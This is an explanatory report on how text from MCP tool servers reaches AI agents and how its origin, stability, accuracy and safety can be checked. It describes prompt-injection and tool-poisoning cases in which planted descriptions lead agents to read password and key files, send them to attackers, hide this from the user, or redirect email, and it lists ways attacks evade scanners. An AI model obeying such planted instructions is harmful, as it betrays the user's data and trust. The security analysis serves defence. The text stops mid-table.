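# Who verifies what an AI agent reads from external tool servers

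## How text from a tool server reaches the model

An AI agent is an application in which a large language model works on a task by using tools, such as those for searching a database, editing a file or sending an email. The model produces only text, so to use a tool it writes a request, another program runs the tool, and the output comes back to the model as more text. Many of these tools belong to outside companies or volunteers, who also write the explanations the model uses to learn what each tool is for. That text can affect what the agent does, for better or worse, so it matters who checks it and what anyone handling it along the way can check.

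Most of the evidence concerns the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in November 2024 for connecting AI applications to external tools. Hou, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, trace the growth of tool use to function calling, a feature OpenAI introduced in 2023 that let a model request a call to an outside program in a structured format. Developers still had to define the interface to each service by hand. MCP removes much of that work because an application can discover a server's tools while it is running, and the server supplies their descriptions.

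### The parties

The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work among three kinds of program: hosts, clients and servers. The host is the AI application the user runs, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Cursor. It controls what enters the model's context, which is all the text available to the model when it produces its next output. The host runs one client for each server, and that client maintains the connection and carries messages in both directions. The server provides the tools and may run on the user's own machine or on someone else's computers across the internet.

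Many developers build their agents with a framework, a software library such as LangChain or LlamaIndex that gives the model a standard way to reach tools and passes the tools' text to it. Users often find servers through a registry, a catalogue of servers that other people have published. In spring 2025, Hou and colleagues already wrote of thousands of community-built servers. Beretta, Carlock and Pease observe in *MCP Tools*, a guide from the software company Elastic, that many users, including non-technical ones, install servers straight from public repositories with little review.

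### One session, step by step

Suppose a user asks an assistant about the weather in New York, and the assistant has a connection to a weather server. The messages below follow the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the specification of 28 July 2026. ("Session" has its everyday sense here. That revision removed sessions from the protocol itself, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), and every request now stands on its own.)

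1. The client sends the server a `tools/list` request.
2. The server returns its list. Each entry has a name (`get_weather`), a description of what the tool does, and an input schema, which is a machine-readable account of the parameters the tool accepts. The schema contains prose too: the location parameter has the note "City name or zip code".
3. The host puts these entries into the model's context, next to the user's question and the host's own standing instructions (the system prompt).
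4. The model picks a tool and writes out a call, with "New York" as the location.
5. The host may show the call to the user for approval. The client then sends it to the server as a `tools/call` request, and the server runs its code.
6. The server returns a result, here a line about temperature and cloud. The host adds it to the context and runs the model again, and the model either answers the user or makes another call.

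Text from the server therefore enters the context twice, as tool entries at step 3 and as a result at step 6. A registry could have reviewed the tool entries, which exist before anyone asks a question, but not the result, which doesn't exist until the call.

| Text | Who writes it | Who could read it before the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Tool names, descriptions, parameter notes | The server's developer | A registry, when it lists the server; the client and host, on arrival; the user, if the host displays them |
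| Server instructions (general guidance on using the server) | The server's developer | The same parties |
| Results | The server's code, often with text from elsewhere | The server's operator; the client and host; the user, if the host pauses to show them |
| Error messages | The server's code | The same parties as for results |
| Documents inside a result, or behind a link in it | Whoever wrote the document | The client and host; the server's operator, if the document passes through the server |

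The developer often writes a tool's description as a comment in the program. Beretta and colleagues show this with FastMCP, a framework for building servers. It uses a function's name as the tool's name, the comment beneath it as the description, and the function's parameters as the input schema. The model therefore reads a comment that looks like a note from one programmer to another.

Model Context Protocol (2024), the first version of the specification, defined a tool's description as a "human-readable description of functionality", and the current wording is nearly the same. But the description matters mainly because the model reads it. The current page on tools advises developers whose servers keep something between calls, such as a shopping basket, to state in the description how long it lasts, so that the model can take this into account.

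Smaller pieces of text, such as error messages and parameter names, can also affect what the model does. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, clients should pass a tool's error messages to the model so that it can correct its call and try again. Beretta and colleagues argue that a parameter name that hints at a summary of the user's environment can lead a helpful model to fill in sensitive details that nobody asked for.

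### Descriptions act before any tool runs

Server instructions show how text from a tool server can affect a model when everyone is honest. The Model Context Protocol's *Discovery* (2026) defines them as optional natural-language guidance for the model, and a host may put them in the system prompt. In a post on the project's official blog, Model Context Protocol (2025), a contributor reports a small test with GitHub's server. He ran 40 code-review sessions, half of them with an added instruction about the order in which to use three review tools. GPT-5-Mini followed that order in 8 of 10 sessions with the instruction and 2 of 10 without it. Claude Sonnet 4 followed it in 9 of 10 sessions with the instruction and all 10 without it, so there was no room for improvement. Ten sessions per condition is too few to measure the effect exactly, but the difference for GPT-5-Mini is probably not just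 luck, and it is the change the instruction's writer intended.

A dishonest writer can use a tool description in the same way. In April 2025 the security firm Trail of Bits described an attack it called "line jumping" in *Jumping the line*. The attack relies on the timing in steps 2 and 3. The description enters the context as soon as the client has the tool list, before the user has approved a call or the model has made one. The researchers wrote a description that told the model to add a harmful extra command whenever it used the command line. The applications and models they tested, including Claude Desktop, followed this instruction while working with other tools, and the tool with the harmful description never had to run.

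A malicious tool description gets around two protections. The first is user approval at step 5, which covers only calls. By then the description has already influenced the model, and the user sees a call to a familiar tool with altered contents. The second is isolation between servers. They are designed not to read the whole conversation or see into one another, and at the level of network connections they can't. But the host merges text from all of them into a single context, so one server's description can change how the model uses another server's tool, and the model can carry data between the two servers without any direct link.

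Hosts can limit which tools they expose to the model. Visual Studio Code and Claude Desktop, for instance, let the user switch off individual tools. But according to *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026), which proposes an entry check on servers, the typical host exposes every tool on the server's list, so whoever admits a server admits all of its tool descriptions, including any that it adds or changes later.

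### Instructions and information in one stream

A model may obey a tool's description because it receives instructions and data together, as one long sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words), and predicts what comes next. A conventional program can keep the two apart. Hosts mark which text came from the user and which from a tool, and developers train models to respect those marks. This makes a model less likely to obey the wrong text, but no mechanism outside the model enforces the distinction.

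*Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, published in December 2025 by the NCSC, the British government's cyber security agency, treats all such measures as attempts to impose the ideas of "instruction" and "data" on a technology that "inherently does not distinguish between the two". ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the agency as saying that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'". SQL injection is an old attack in which text that someone types into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the text to the database separately. The NCSC doubts that anyone will find an equally complete remedy for language models.

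In a prompt injection attack, text from an outside source gets a model to follow instructions that its user did not give. The Record's coverage of the NCSC's advice gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening system to approve it. The attacker doesn't need access to the system, only a way to put text where the model will read it. In MCP, according to *MCPThreatHive* (2026), anyone who can put text into a tool description, a resource or an external document can influence the model's decisions without changing any code.

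### The calculator demonstration

Tool poisoning is prompt injection placed in a tool's description or other metadata. The term comes from *MCP Security Notification*, which the Swiss security company Invariant Labs published on 1 April 2025 with a demonstration that later work often refers to.

The researchers built a server with one tool, whose code only added two numbers. But the tool also had a third parameter, a free-text side note, and its description contained instructions for the model to read certain files on the user's machine and copy their contents into the note. One was a configuration file that often holds passwords for other servers, and another held a key for logging in to remote computers. The instructions also included not mentioning any of this and talking about arithmetic instead. When the researchers connected the server to Cursor and used the tool for a sum, the agent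 read the files and sent their contents to the server.

Cursor asked for confirmation first, but its dialog shortened the tool's name and, even in the extended view, left out part of what the agent was about to send, so the key was not visible. The user could not have caught the problem earlier either, because Cursor showed that the tool existed but did not show its description. Luca Beurer-Kellner, one of the two researchers, stresses in his own account that he injected no code. The model followed the instructions in its prompt, and the client passed the output along.

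In a second experiment, the researchers connected the calculator alongside a trusted server for sending email. The calculator's description contained a false rule about the email tool, and the agent sent every message to the attacker's address without using the calculator, even when the user had named a different recipient. Invariant Labs also warned that a server can change a description after the user has approved it, so finding nothing wrong on first reading would have given little assurance.

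The researchers wrote both the malicious servers and the tests, used a single host, and reported no success rate. Their result shows that the attack was possible in early 2025, but it can't be used to estimate how often it would succeed against a current model.

### The confused deputy and the trust boundaries

Computer security had a name for this pattern long before language models. In 1988, Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* described a compiler (a program that turns source code into something a machine can run) that kept usage records in a system billing file. University of Texas lecture notes, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, outline the story. The compiler had permission to write to the billing file, but ordinary users did not. Users could choose where the compiler put its debugging output, and a user who chose the billing file got the compiler to overwrite it. The operating system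 allowed this because it checked the compiler's permission to write there. Hardy concluded that the compiler drew authority from both its user and the system and had no way to keep the two apart.

A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using authority they don't have themselves. In the calculator demonstration, the agent was the deputy. The user had given it access to the files, and the server's author, who had no access, used a paragraph of text to get the agent to use its own. The NCSC prefers to describe the problem this way rather than as code injection, and calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy".

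Such confusion can begin at trust boundaries, the points where data passes from a party with one level of trust to a component with another. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) ranks the parties in MCP from most to least trusted: the host, the client, the server (which deserves conditional trust), and the outside services from which the server gets its data. The weather session crosses several of these boundaries.

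A tool server can pass on text from websites, databases and other people's documents, so even an honest server can deliver hostile text. Beretta and colleagues retell a case, also from Invariant Labs, in which an attacker posts an issue (a bug report or request) in a public GitHub repository. When a developer asks an agent to check the open issues, the agent reads the planted text, collects material from the developer's private repositories and publishes that material. No flaw in GitHub's server explains the attack.

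Between the server and the client, text leaves the operator's control and enters the user's application. The encryption on the connection proves that the host has reached the address it asked for, but *Attested Tool-Server Admission* points out that an address with a valid certificate may still belong to someone the host should not accept as a tool supplier. The server's name does not establish who runs it either, because the server reports the name itself and the protocol does not verify it. MCP also moved this boundary. *MCPShield* (2026) observes that when third parties supply the tools, both the descriptions and the results come from outside the agent developer's control.

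The host adds tool descriptions and results to the model's context, alongside the user's messages. Before it does, the host can identify which client each piece of text came through and can withhold it. After that, only the model's own judgment stops it from treating a server's text as the user's request.

Text crosses the last boundary in the other direction, from the model to the server. In June 2026, an individual contributor submitted a draft to the IETF, which publishes the internet's technical standards. The draft would require servers to treat everything in a tool call as untrusted, because anyone who influences what the model reads can influence what it sends. It has no official standing, but its reasoning is sound. For example, a sentence in a calculator tool's description may cause a well-meaning user's agent to send a harmful request to a well-run email server.

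## What it means to verify a text: origin, stability, accuracy and safety

A registry or host that calls a tool description "verified" could mean any of four things: a known publisher wrote it, it hasn't changed since someone approved it, it describes the tool correctly, or reading it won't cause a model to act against the user. A text can pass some of these checks and fail others, and the methods used for each check have little in common.

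| Question | What a "yes" would show | How to get one |
|---|---|---|
| Origin: who wrote the text? | The holder of a particular key issued exactly this text | A digital signature |
| Stability: is it the text someone approved? | Nothing in it differs from the approved version | Hash pinning |
| Accuracy: does it describe the tool truly? | The tool does what the text says and has no effects that the text leaves out | Comparing the text with the code or with what the tool does |
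| Safety: will reading it turn the agent against its user? | A particular agent, with particular tools and data, won't act on it to the user's harm | Judging the content and testing agents on it, neither of which gives certainty |

MCP has no built-in way to verify a text's origin, stability, accuracy or safety. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to the protocol, notes that it lacks signed tool definitions, stored hashes and a permanent record of changes. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* that the protocol also doesn't require clients to validate the information servers provide about their tools. The July 2026 revision did not change this. Its official list of changes includes caching and stricter rules for logging in to servers, but no signing, pinning or renewed approval of tool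 definitions.

### Origin: digital signatures

A digital signature ties a text to a key. For a tool definition (its name, description and schemas) it works like this:

1. The publisher generates two linked keys, keeps the private one secret and gives out the public one.
2. The publisher writes the definition in a fixed format, so that the same content always produces the same bytes, and computes a hash of it. A hash is a short fingerprint: the common SHA-256 method gives 256 bits for a text of any length. Changing one letter gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same one.
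3. The publisher combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature, and sends it along with the definition.
4. The client computes the hash of the text it received and checks the signature against it with the public key. The check succeeds only if someone with the private key signed those exact bytes.

The client also needs to know whose public key it has. A host can ship with a list of accepted keys, or rely on certificates like those that websites use. A third option mentioned in *Attested Tool-Server Admission* is a transparency log, a public record that anyone can inspect for keys or signatures that shouldn't be there. If an attacker gets their own key accepted as the publisher's, or steals the publisher's key, the attacker's signatures will pass the check.

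Developers can add signatures without waiting for the protocol, and *MCP Does Not Stand for Misuse Cryptography Protocol* (2025) reports that many MCP implementations already do. But it matters what they sign. The signed document that *Attested Tool-Server Admission* proposes must include the server's identity, publisher, version and clearance level, though it need not include tool descriptions.

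Even a signature over an entire tool doesn't show what the tool does. In *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) built a validly signed tool for extracting text from documents. It did its advertised job, but it also kept material from earlier calls and hid it in the next request to its usual text-recognition service. They ran the tool under a defence from Meta that restricts where tools can send data. In its strongest configuration, the defence blocked a direct transfer to an unlisted address every time. The hidden leak went to a permitted address and succeeded in all three trials under each of seven configurations. The malicious part was code, but a signature on a paragraph of text has the same limit.

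### Stability: the rug pull

A rug pull is a change to a tool's definition, made after approval, that turns a harmless tool into a harmful one. *MCP-38* describes a case in which a security team audits and approves a server, and weeks later an attacker breaks into it and rewrites the description of its file-reading tool. The publisher can make the same change without breaking in. Totten (2026) stresses in *A Remote MCP Server Can Rug Pull You* that the operator of a remote server can change the text at any time.

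Servers can also change their tools for legitimate reasons. trackr.live's *Detecting MCP Rug Pulls When an Approved Tool Rewrites Its Own Description* gives the example of a database server that offers new tools as new tables appear. It isn't clear how often malicious changes happen. PolicyLayer's *MCP rug pull*, a vendor's reference page, reports working demonstrations but no confirmed attack on a production system with named victims as of April 2026. A vendor's failure to find such an attack is weak evidence that none has happened, especially since the victim would have little to notice.

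MCP does have a message for announcing that tools have changed, which sounds like a safeguard. The Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) and the Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026) set out what happens:

1. The client fetches the tool list and keeps a copy. The server's reply says how long the client can treat the copy as fresh, for example five minutes.
2. If the client wants to hear about changes sooner, it opens a subscription and asks for notices about the tool list. Servers must not send notices that a client hasn't asked for.
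3. When the tools change, the server should send a notice. In the specification's example, this says only that the list has changed, without saying how.
4. The client treats its copy as out of date and fetches the list again. The host can then give the new descriptions to the model.

None of these steps involves asking the user for consent. The notice is meant to give the client the current tool list, but the user approved an older version, and the client has no instruction to compare the two. *ChainWatch* (2026) lists the lack of a built-in way to detect changed definitions among the protocol's weaknesses.

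A dishonest operator can also leave out the notice, since operators announce their own changes. The client will still fetch the new text the next time it needs the list after its copy expires. Host developers can add a consent step, because the Model Context Protocol leaves the user interface to them.

### Hash pinning

With pinning, a client or an intermediary stores the hash of an approved definition and compares it with the hash of every later version. MCPProxy's *Tool-Level Quarantine* documents a working example. MCPProxy, a program that sits between the host and its servers, computes a SHA-256 hash over each tool's name, description and input schema. If the hash differs from the approved one, MCPProxy marks the tool as changed and blocks it. It also blocks new tools until someone approves them.

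A pin protects only the fields that go into the hash. MCP tool definitions can also include a title, an output schema (the expected format of results, which can contain prose notes) and annotations about the tool's behaviour. Going by the documentation, a server could change any of these without changing MCPProxy's hash. In *hardened-mcp-server*, a personal learning project, the developer jkelly-dev1 reports that pinning only what the approval dialog had shown caught 1 of 8 cases. One person chose the cases, so the ratio means little, but the result shows why a pin should cover everything the model could read.

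Results are harder to verify. Nobody can approve tomorrow's weather report in advance, so there is no earlier hash to compare it with. A publisher can sign a result when the server produces it, but the signature only establishes the result's origin.

Pinning also can't help if the first version was already bad. When MCPProxy first connects to a server that the user trusts, it automatically approves all the server's current tools as the baseline. This is convenient, and reasonable if the user has good reason to trust the server. But the calculator that Invariant Labs built had harmful instructions in its description from the start. Pinning it on first connection would have approved that description and triggered no warning unless it changed. If the publisher had later removed the instructions, the pin would have blocked the repaired version.

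### ETDI: signed versions and declared permissions

Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, propose to combine signatures and pinning in an extension to MCP, the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface. Publishers sign each definition and give it a version number, and any change requires a new signed version. The definition also lists the permissions the tool needs. When a client receives one, it goes through these steps:

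1. It checks the signature with the publisher's public key and rejects the tool if the check fails.
2. It looks for an earlier approval of the same tool. If there is none, it asks the user.
3. If the version number is the same but the hash is different, it records suspected tampering and asks the user to approve the tool again.
4. If the version number is higher, it asks the user to approve the new version. If it is lower, a local policy decides whether to allow the tool, warn the user or block it.
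5. It stores the version, hash and permissions that the user approved.

Bhatt and colleagues call these versions immutable, but at step 3 the user can accept altered text under an old version number. A stricter client would refuse the altered text, because an honest publisher would have issued a new version.

The fuller design uses OAuth, a widely used standard that lets a service give an application limited permissions (scopes) without sharing a password. An identity provider, a service that vouches for publishers, issues a signed token naming the tool, its version and its scopes. The client accepts tokens only from providers it trusts, and a provider can revoke them if something goes wrong. An optional policy engine then checks every call based on the tool, the action, the file or service affected, and the circumstances. This check is a form of confinement, and it could stop a harmful call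 even if the tool's definition had passed every other check.

ETDI would improve protection against impersonation. In one of the proposal's examples, an attacker copies the description of a document scanner and claims to be the same company. Without the company's private key, the attacker can't produce a valid signature. Bhatt and colleagues call this attack "tool poisoning", though the term usually means something else. A signature does little against tool poisoning in the usual sense, because whoever wrote the poisoned calculator could have signed it.

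The proposal is weaker against its own example of a rug pull. In that example, a wallpaper tool has permission to use the internet and change the desktop background. Weeks later, its publisher alters the code to search the user's documents for financial information, but keeps the old name and version number. ETDI allows a tool's definition to include a hash of its API contract, the formal description of the requests it accepts. But the tool can start searching documents without accepting any new kind of request, so the definition and its hash could stay the same. The declared permissions would then have to protect the user, and they could do so only if something on the user's machine enforced them.

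Bhatt and colleagues present a prototype but do not report how many attacks it stops. They acknowledge that it would add delays and work, require more approvals from users, and need both publishers and clients to adopt it. There is some precedent for such adoption. Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025), in *Systematization of Knowledge*, note that browser extensions and the package registries npm and PyPI also began as very open systems and adopted stronger signing and publisher checks after malicious packages appeared.

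### Accuracy: does the tool do what the text says?

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, give accuracy an exact definition. They compare the functions a description claims (Φ_claim) with those the code has (Φ_act), and the side effects it discloses (Ψ_claim) with those the code produces (Ψ_act). A description is inconsistent with the code if

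Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act, or Ψ_act ⊄ Ψ_claim.

Here ⊄ means "is not contained in". The first condition covers descriptions that claim too much as well as those that claim too little. The second covers only descriptions that omit an effect the tool actually has, so a description may still warn of effects that never happen.

One of their examples is a weather tool. Its description mentions only looking up the weather, but the code also saves the city in a usage history, updates a profile of the user and sends the query to an analytics service. The developer may have had an innocent reason, such as personal recommendations. The model still chooses the tool from a description that omits all of this, and the user may never find out.

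Shi and colleagues compared the descriptions of 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers with their code and found inconsistencies in 9.93% of them, or about 1,900 tools. Most involved the tool's function, and overclaiming was especially common. Their program asked a language model whether each description and its code were consistent, asked separately whether they were inconsistent, and added another round when the answers conflicted. This should reduce the model's tendency to agree with the question, but the 9.93% is still a model's estimate. Many of the inconsistencies probably don't come from attackers, since descriptions also become inaccurate when developers change the code without updating them.

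The Model Context Protocol uses origin in place of accuracy for annotations, the optional properties in which a server describes its tools' behaviour. Clients must treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from trusted servers. A publisher's record is some evidence of whether its next claim is accurate, and often the only evidence a client has. But a good record is poor evidence that a publisher has not been careless, because reputable developers also forget to update documentation.

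### Safety: what will the agent do after reading it?

A text's safety depends partly on which agent reads it. An instruction to read a configuration file before using a tool is harmless if the agent can't open files, but it could start a theft if the agent has access to a folder of passwords. Huang and colleagues tested seven clients against poisoned tools, six of them with the same model, and found that outcomes differed between clients. A finding that a tool description is safe therefore applies only to the combination of model, host and other tools tested, and someone should repeat the test when any of these changes.

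Scanners and human reviewers can look for instructions that don't belong in a description, though they will miss some and flag some legitimate text. Signatures and hashes can't help detect these instructions, because the attack depends on what the text means. *MCPGuard* (2025) describes this as a shift from attacks on how code runs to attacks on how a model interprets language.

### One weather tool, four questions

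Suppose a weather company signs the definition of the specification's `get_weather` tool, which is described as getting the current weather for a location. A user approves the definition, and the client pins it. A month later, the company starts offering forecasts for whole trips. It adds instructions to the description for the model to look up the user's travel plans in their calendar and send them with every weather request. The company also states there that it keeps the plans for marketing. The new description accurately reflects the new code, and the company signs the new definition with the same key.

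- **Origin:** yes. The company wrote the new text, and a client that checks only signatures will accept it without a warning.
- **Stability:** no. The hash has changed, so the pin blocks the tool. Under ETDI the client would ask the user to approve the new version, and if the user agreed, the answer would become yes. A client that follows only the protocol's own steps would fetch the new description and carry on.
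- **Accuracy:** yes. The tool does what the description says, and the description leaves nothing out.
- **Safety:** no, if the agent can read the calendar. Someone who asks whether it will rain in New York could end up giving a marketing department their travel plans for the year.

Small changes to the story give different answers:

| What the company does | Origin | Stability | Accuracy | Safety of the text |
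|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adds the calendar instruction later and changes the code to match | Yes | No, until the user approves again | Yes | No |
| Includes the calendar instruction and matching code from the start | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Keeps the original description but secretly starts recording cities | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Cryptography can verify origin and stability, the first two columns, but not accuracy or safety, because checking a signature or a hash doesn't examine the tool's code or the agent's behaviour. In the third row, the signature would be valid, the hash unchanged and the description accurate, and the agent would still send the calendar. The text in the last row is safe because it gives the model no reason to do anything wrong, but it is inaccurate because it no longer describes what happens to the user's data.

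## Why documentation is harder to check than code

Developers have been checking other people's code for decades, so it would be convenient if registries and hosts could check tool descriptions in the same way. The argument that they can't goes like this:

1. Code has a defined meaning, so people can check its types, test it, analyse it and run it in isolation.
2. The effect of a sentence depends on the model that reads it, the task and the other text in the context.
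3. Legitimate documentation is full of instructions, so finding an instruction doesn't show that anything is wrong.
4. Therefore no fixed rule separates guidance from manipulation.

The argument holds up fairly well, though it flatters code, and its conclusion rules out fewer kinds of check than it seems to.

### What a defined meaning makes possible

*Don't believe everything you read* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hypothetical tool described as looking up a user's profile in a database. The paper shows two programs that could implement it. One returns the profile but also updates the user's last access time, and the other deletes the user. A model choosing a tool would see the same description in both cases.

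Someone with the code has several ways to catch the deletion. The deleting program returns a status message where a profile should be, so a check on data types could reveal a problem. A test could add a made-up user to a throwaway database, call the tool and check whether the user is still there. Static analysis, which examines code without running it, could list every command that changes the database. A reviewer could run the tool in a sandbox, a closed environment with no real data and no network. These results hold for anyone who runs the same code under the same conditions.

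Tool descriptions get much less of this scrutiny. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) contrasts MCP with conventional interfaces between programs, which rarely change and which machines can validate. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) points out that static analysis doesn't cover descriptions because they are just text. The paper's screening tool, MCPInspect, examines both code and descriptions. Among servers from four public registries, it found 833 with exploitable flaws in their code and only 18 with suspicious or vulnerable descriptions. Bad descriptions may be that rare, or MCPInspect may be better at finding code flaws than misleading text.

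### Nobody can fully verify code either

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no program can correctly decide, for every other program, whether it has a given property of behaviour, unless all programs have the property or none do. This result, known as Rice's theorem, limits every code checker. For example, no checker can always determine whether a tool will ever send data to an outside address. The tool could run a calculation first and send the data only if the calculation finishes. To be right every time, the checker would have to determine whether any given calculation will finish, which Alan Turing had already shown no program can do.

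Malicious code gets past human reviewers too. A maintainer of XZ Utils, a widely used compression library, spent about two years earning the other developers' trust and then hid a backdoor in its releases. An engineer discovered it in 2024 after noticing that remote logins had become slightly slow, but by then it had reached test versions of several Linux distributions.

Ordinary code scanners also do little to show whether a tool's description is true. Shi and colleagues ran two of them, Semgrep and Bandit, on 197 tools whose descriptions didn't match their code. Semgrep flagged 5 and Bandit flagged 34. Both are designed to find insecure code, not mismatched descriptions, so a clean scan doesn't establish that a tool matches its description.

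Code is easier to check than documentation because it allows useful partial checks, not because it can be fully verified. Rice's theorem rules out a checker that is right about every program, but not one that is overcautious. A type checker rejects any program that it can't show to follow the rules, including some harmless ones, and the programmer rewrites the code until it passes. A sandbox can work without analyzing the code at all. If it blocks the network, the tool can't send data anywhere, whatever its code.

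Rejecting every tool description that might influence a model works badly because descriptions are meant to influence the model, so no one could rewrite one to pass. Running an agent in a sandbox after it has read a description is only a partial check, because the tester learns just what that agent did in that run.

Tests of code aren't conclusive either, because malicious code can behave well in a sandbox and badly elsewhere. But the condition that triggers the bad behaviour is in the code or the data it loads, and an analyst who looks hard enough can find it. Whether a tool description triggers bad behaviour depends in large part on the model's billions of numerical weights, which nobody can yet read the way an analyst reads code.

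### The same words have different effects on different models

*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) provides the best evidence that a text's effect depends on its reader. The study ran 45 attack scenarios on 18 models through 12 set-ups (eleven frameworks and one direct connection to the model), for a total of 9,720 combinations. In each test the agent had an ordinary task, an honest server with five tools and a malicious server, and a shared folder contained a made-up secret. An attack counted as successful if the agent issued a call that served the attacker's purpose, such as one aimed at the attacker's address, or if that address received a request.

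Attacks succeeded 22.9% of the time overall, but on the same scenarios the rate ranged from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro. Newer or larger models weren't always safer. Attacks succeeded 43.7% of the time against Mistral Large 3, compared with 21.6% against its predecessor, Mistral Large 2. The secret was confirmed to have reached the attacker in only 12.1% of successful attacks, so the rates measure harmful actions by the agent more than completed thefts. The rates can still be used to compare models, although some models may have done well because their training included similar attacks.

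The way a framework presents the text can also matter. Nine of the set-ups had success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%, while smolagents, which shows tools to the model as Python code, reached 34.4%.

Shaikh and Montaruli ran the whole experiment twice, and 635 of the 9,720 combinations of model, framework and scenario gave a different verdict the second time. Some of these differences may come from service errors, but language model output is usually partly random, so a single clean test of a description can't show that the next run will be clean.

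Programs also depend on their surroundings, such as the versions of the libraries they use, but their developers can pin those versions. Someone who writes a tool description can't choose which model will read it, what else will be in the context, or what the user will ask for.

### Honest descriptions give orders too

A tool description that only stated facts would often be poor documentation. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) examined 10,831 MCP servers and found 7,894 cases of repeated tool names and 3,093 of missing descriptions of what a tool returns. When two tools share a name, the natural remedy is a sentence telling the model which one to use for which job. Shi and colleagues sensibly advise developers to spell out a tool's defaults, limits and side effects, which also adds directions to the description.

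Attackers write in the same style as honest developers. The most successful attacks in Shaikh and Montaruli's test named a legitimate tool, gave a specific destination for the data and offered a reason, such as record keeping. An honest tool description could do all three. For example, the description of a company's software release tool might include an instruction to report every release to an audit address, using the company's logging tool, because company policy requires it. The same text would be an attack if an attacker owned the address.

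The strongest argument against a fixed rule is that a rule that looks only at the words must treat both texts alike, so it will be wrong about one of them. But a rule could also use other information. For example, a host with a list of the company's addresses could tell the two cases apart, provided someone keeps the list up to date.

### A scanner with three rules

A rule that is sometimes wrong might still be useful, depending on how often it is wrong. Shaikh and Montaruli built a scanner that checks descriptions when an agent first connects to a server. It looks for instruction patterns (a command followed by a tool name or web address), encoded text, and descriptions longer than 500 characters. They ran it on the 95 descriptions in their attack scenarios and on 125 harmless ones from ten servers, including GitHub's.

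| Check | Attack scenarios rejected (of 45) | Harmless descriptions flagged (of 125) |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction pattern | 20 | 6 |
| Encoded text | 0 | 1 |
| More than 500 characters | 2 | 3 |
| Any of the three | 20 | 9 |

Six of the nine false alarms came from descriptions that merely named a sibling tool, as good documentation needs to do, for example by telling the model to use a different file reader instead.

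The scanner missed 25 scenarios for several reasons. In some, the instruction was in a tool's result or elsewhere outside the description, where the scanner couldn't find it. Others phrased the instruction as a policy, wrote it in another language or used invisible characters. The check for encoded text missed every encoded attack because it looked for two common formats and the attacks used a third. Some of the missed attacks were among the most dangerous. Instructions in another language, combined with an appeal to compliance, succeeded 66.0% of the time.

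If someone added rules for all of these, a real attacker could read the rules and rephrase. The scenarios came from published techniques, not from people trying to beat this scanner. Each new rule would also flag some honest text. For example, a rule against policy statements would flag the audit instruction above no matter who owned the address.

### Why most of the flags would be wrong

A false-alarm rate of 7.2% sounds tolerable, but it applies to the harmless descriptions, and nearly all descriptions are harmless. Suppose a registry holds 1,000 descriptions and 10 of them are poisoned. At the scanner's rates, it would expect these results:

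| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 4.4 | 5.6 | 10 |
| Harmless | 71.3 | 918.7 | 990 |
| Total | 75.7 | 924.3 | 1,000 |

The scanner would raise about 76 flags, and about 4 of them would be right. In general, if a share *p* of descriptions is poisoned, and the scanner catches a share *c* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, the share of flags that are right is

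*pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

With *p* = 0.01, *c* = 0.444 and *f* = 0.072, this comes to just under 6%.

The 44.4% is a rate per scenario, used here as a rate per description. A scenario counted as rejected if the scanner flagged any of its descriptions, and some scenarios had no poisoned description to find, so the true rate per description could be higher or lower. This makes little difference, because even a scanner that caught all 10 poisoned descriptions, with the same false-alarm rate, would raise about 81 flags, 71 of them wrong. For half the flags to be right at the original catch rate, the scanner could wrongly flag only about one harmless description in 220.

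The false-alarm rate is also uncertain. With a sample of 125, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 13%, and the sample came from only ten servers. The 1% share of poisoned descriptions is only an illustration. If the real share is lower, an even smaller share of the flags will be correct.

The flags would still be useful, because a flagged description is about six times as likely to be poisoned as one picked at random, and a registry's staff could read all 76 flagged descriptions in a day or two. But a host that blocked every flagged tool would disable about 7% of harmless ones. More than half of the poisoned descriptions would also go unreviewed, because they would be among the 924 with no flag.

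### Comparing a description with its code

Text is easier to check when there is something fixed to compare it with. A tool's description can be checked for accuracy against the tool's code. The study by Shi and colleagues shows how often the two disagree and how well a language model can judge whether they do.

Their figure of 9.93% covers all 19,200 tools they extracted, including 2,170 that had no description to be wrong. Among the remaining 17,030, they found mismatches in 11.2%. At least one mismatch turned up on 35% of the servers, though 183 of the 2,214 servers accounted for 60% of all cases. Some of the examples would be funny if people weren't relying on these tools:

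- A tool for local weather forecasts looked up exchange rates.
- A trading tool promised to ask for the user's approval before submitting an order, but its code submitted the order directly.
- A converter for "local" PDF files uploaded them to an outside service.
- A tool that was supposed to repeat a message added a secret key to its reply.

For each tool, the program collected the code and the functions it called, up to three levels deep, and picked out sensitive operations such as network requests. Without running the tool, it then gave all this and the tool's description to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and asked the two opposite questions described earlier.

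The researchers checked 400 of the results by hand. Two of them reviewed each one independently, and a third settled disagreements. They found 197 real mismatches and 203 consistent pairs. They also tried each question separately, and their reported rates correspond to these counts:

| Question to the model | Real mismatches found (of 197) | False alarms (of 203) |
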